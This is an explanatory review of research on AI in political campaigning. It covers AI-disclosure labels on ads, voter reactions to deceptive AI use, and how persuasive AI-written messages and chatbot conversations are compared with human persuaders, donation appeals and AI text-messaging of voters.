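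Scott Brennen, who led that experiment, described it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). Participants saw two ads for invented county commission candidates, who appeared to be Republicans, Democrats or neither. Some ads carried Michigan's label, which states that the video "has been manipulated by technical means" and shows something that didn't happen. Others carried Florida's, which states that generative AI created all or part of the video, and the rest had no label.

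The labels lowered people's ratings of candidates from their own party and of candidates with no party. The effects were small, partly because many viewers didn't notice the labels. Ratings of the other party's candidates didn't fall, and Brennen said this was because they were already low. Brennen also pointed out that ads seldom change which candidate people choose but can help raise money and bring out a party's own supporters, who were the people that rated their party's candidates lower because of the labels.

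In attack ads, a label lowered ratings of the attacking candidate but did not affect ratings of the target. This suggests that labels could hurt the many 2026 advertisers who put a fake version of an opponent on screen. It could also help explain the AAPC Foundation's result, since its mock ad criticised an opponent.

Viewers who saw Michigan's label generally assumed that someone had used ordinary video editing, and didn't think of AI unless a label mentioned it. The Foundation's notice used both "manipulated" and "artificial intelligence", so it may have led viewers to suspect both.

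### Whether voters punish campaigns for using AI

Jungherr and colleagues found no penalty for parties that used AI, even to deceive. Their paper appeared in the journal *Political Communication* in 2026, but they collected the data between April and June 2024, when AI-made campaign ads were still rare. They preregistered all three studies, recording their predictions and methods before starting.

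The first study asked 1,199 people about 15 ways a campaign might use AI. Seventy-two percent were worried about deepfakes that attack an opponent, 63 percent about AI that writes campaign material, 54 percent about AI transcription and 50 percent about AI that helps allocate resources.

In the second study, 1,985 people either read a short text about one use of AI (deception, voter outreach or internal campaign work) or read nothing. Those who read about deception were more worried, but their opinions of the parties didn't change significantly. In the third study, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents learned about deceptive AI use by one party's candidates. Partisans thought their own party's behaviour violated norms but didn't rate the party lower. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether any change is too small to matter, and found no substantial shift in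 any group.

These results give further reason to doubt the many adults who told Verasight they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI to write its material. Jungherr and colleagues found no comparable reaction to much worse behaviour. However, they measured opinions of whole parties, which are harder to change than opinions of one candidate, and a short text is probably less upsetting than a fake video.

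Deceptive campaigns may turn people against AI in general. In the second study, 38 percent of people who read about such campaigns supported an immediate halt to developing and using powerful AI, compared with 29 percent of those who read nothing. A consultant could make a deepfake without hurting the client's party, but add to public pressure for rules that affect every other consultant.

A newer experiment did find a penalty. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 Britons in February 2026 and 1,800 Americans in March. Participants named an issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to contact them. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and its stated aim was either to inform or to persuade.

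On seven-point scales, Americans rated contact by AI 0.58 points less acceptable than contact by a human and viewed the organisation behind it 0.55 points more negatively. They also saw it as less beneficial and as a slightly greater threat to their freedom, and they were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. The British results were similar. In both countries, however, AI made no difference to people's willingness to take part. Among Americans, openly trying to persuade lowered acceptability by 0.50 points, almost as much as using AI did. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the combination of AI and persuasion was not especially unpopular.

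### Labels on commercial ads and written arguments

MediaScience, an advertising research company, found no significant harm from AI labels in a 2026 test of 900 Americans. It showed people an AI-made video ad with one of four labels or with none. Marketing Dive gives these results:

| Label on the ad | Realised it was AI-made | Liked the ad | Positive view of the brand | Recognised the brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
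| None | 36% | 63% | 51% | 88% |
| Text, first three seconds | 46% | 70% | 51% | 92% |
| Text, seconds four to six | 40% | 70% | 49% | 91% |
| Text throughout | 49% | 69% | 49% | 87% |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 56% | 44% | 91% |

TV Technology's *Study* describes the first column as memory of the ad. That must be a mistake, because the article also reports that the early and continuous text labels raised awareness of AI by 28 and 36 percent, which match the column's increases from 36 to 46 and from 36 to 49.

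If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 180 people, and chance alone could produce differences of up to about 10 points between them. The test therefore makes a large loss from text labels unlikely but can't rule out a loss of a few points in people's view of the brand. MediaScience also has a commercial interest in the result because it developed MediaPET.ai, a platform for AI video. Half of the people who saw a text label throughout the ad still didn't realise that it was AI-made.

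Studies have found that disclosing the use of AI in ads reduces clicks. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes research comparing ads made by human experts, expert-made ads modified by AI, and ads made entirely by AI. Disclosing the use of AI reduced clicks by about 31 percent in that research, according to The Decoder. Ads made entirely by AI did well on emotional connection and appearance, while viewers found the modified ones less realistic. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports on eight other studies, some using data from Meta, in which disclosure lowered the click-through rate by 2.23 percentage points because people assumed that the advertiser had made little effort. The drop was larger for handmade products. The two figures can't be compared directly because the 31 percent is a relative decline and the 2.23 points an absolute one.

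AI labels don't seem to make written policy arguments less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave people an AI-written message about one of four little-known policies. It told some that an expert AI model wrote the message, some that a human policy expert did, and others nothing about the author. The labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their views, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it. PsyPost reports that 92 percent believed the label, so disbelief can't explain the result. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label.

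Much of the difference in these experiments' results probably comes from what people were judging. Viewers of an ad for an invented candidate know nothing else about the candidate, so if they doubt the ad, they doubt the candidate too. By contrast, people already have firm opinions of the Republican and Democratic parties, and they can judge an argument about an obscure policy on its merits, whoever wrote it. Viewers of a candidate's ad also have to trust a particular face and voice, and an AI label gives them a reason to doubt both.

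The labels also differed, from "an expert AI model", which sounds like a recommendation, to "manipulated", which sounds like an accusation. The AAPC Foundation recorded reactions as its notice appeared, when any effect should be strongest, while most of the other researchers asked questions afterwards.

Few voters see these labels in practice. Gueorguieva and colleagues detected AI in 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images they took from candidates' campaign material, and the campaigns disclosed almost none of it.

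### How persuasive AI-written messages are

The test closest to consultants' ordinary work comes from Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for Democratic and progressive campaigns. AAPC (2024) told its members that skilled teams using AI in this test made ads as persuasive as those from teams without it. If that is typical, AI helps ad makers by saving time or money rather than by winning extra votes.

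AI-written messages can change opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) gave some British adults a 200-word persuasive message from an AI model and had others discuss the issue with the model. With GPT-4o, the conversation shifted opinion by 2.94 percentage points (41 percent) more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points (52 percent). These figures imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about seven points.

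A message of that length resembles a fundraising email or a piece of direct mail. But the participants had agreed to read it as part of a study, whereas most recipients of a campaign email can delete it unopened. The study also compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation, so it doesn't show that AI writes better than a consultant.

Other experiments found no advantage for conversation. Argyle et al. (2025) tested four kinds of AI-written persuasion in two preregistered experiments, including conversations and messages customised to the reader. All four changed attitudes and increased support for candidates who shared the message's position. But neither customised messages nor conversations worked better than a single basic argument, according to *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026). Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues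 (2026) studied 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 election and found that AI-written articles reduced belief in election rumours about as well as chatbots did.

The experiments by Argyle et al. suggest that tailoring may add little to a sound general argument, which is better news for consultants who use AI to write ordinary copy than for firms that sell tailored messages. The experiments didn't test the emotional appeals to voters in hardship that most consultants called ethical in 2025.

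### AI against human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and rated their agreement again. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

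People who talked to an ordinary member of the public moved 4.7 points further towards the position being argued than people who chatted about a neutral subject. Professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament 7.2, elite debaters 8.3 and AI about 13. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

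AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. The limit cut AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation, and the number of claims closely predicted persuasion across humans and AI.

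That finding could explain why some other experiments found no benefit from conversation, since a chat that adds few facts may add little persuasion. It also means AI's lead is unlikely to carry over to most of what consultants produce, because a 30-second ad or a text message has no room for 37 claims, and a person can write a handful of good ones.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up. A consultant can check an email before sending it, but can't check 37 new claims in each of thousands of simultaneous conversations.

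Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A conversation that long before an election may therefore do little for a candidate.

People's opinions of candidates are harder to change than their opinions on policy. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes a study in *Nature* in which more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional ads tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that the shift was "not a huge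 effect". The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

### Donations, petitions and text messages

Campaigns need people to vote and give money as well as agree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In the first experiment, people also gave about eight pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

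Different approaches worked best for changing opinions and for getting signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. Combining all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points. AI changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. A consultant who tests fundraising copy by asking whether readers find it convincing could therefore choose the wrong version.

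In the fourth experiment of the debater study, AI competed with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. The canvassers could communicate only by text, and the donors were giving away money they had just received from the researchers. About four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

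Results for written appeals are mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that language models outperformed humans at writing donation appeals with different degrees of personalisation. But *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) found that AI-written letters to parents about climate change, whether personalised or generic, did not significantly increase donations or policy support compared with a factual message. Because the second study compared a story with facts rather than AI with a human writer, its result casts more doubt on personalised storytelling than on AI.

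No known published field test has randomly assigned a campaign's donors to receive either AI-written or staff-written appeals and compared the money raised. Campaigns could easily run one, because they already test subject lines by sending different versions to random parts of their mailing lists. Firms may have run such tests privately, but they have little reason to share the results with competitors.

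AI has held conversations with real voters by text message. A person almost always writes the first message, and AI takes over when the recipient replies, Eric Wilson explained in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells such a service, told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of recipients reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, 0.5 to 2 percent of all recipients exchange that many.

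Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters on behalf of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 percent, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but the article mentions no comparison with similar voters who weren't texted, so the victory isn't evidence that the assistant worked.

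If every reply had led to a conversation as effective as those in the *Nature* study, the average shift among everyone who received a text would have been less than 0.04 points on the 100-point scale. The first texts might also have affected people who didn't answer, for better or worse. The low response may have little to do with AI, since Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found people as willing to talk to a chatbot as to a human campaigner, and many voters dislike political texts.

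### Perceived and measured benefit

Consultants could be wrong about how much AI helps them, because they see the draft it produces but rarely learn how a different draft would have performed. No known published trial has compared political consultants' estimates of the benefit with a measurement of it.

The closest evidence comes from other kinds of persuasion. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studied AI writing help on the petition site Change.org and found that its introduction changed the petitions but not their results.

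Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar when they coached 43 debaters for eight hours. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which chance could explain.

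A consulting firm could run its own trial by randomly choosing which fundraising emails its staff write with AI. The writers would record their hours and predict how much each email would raise, and the firm would compare those predictions with the actual donations.
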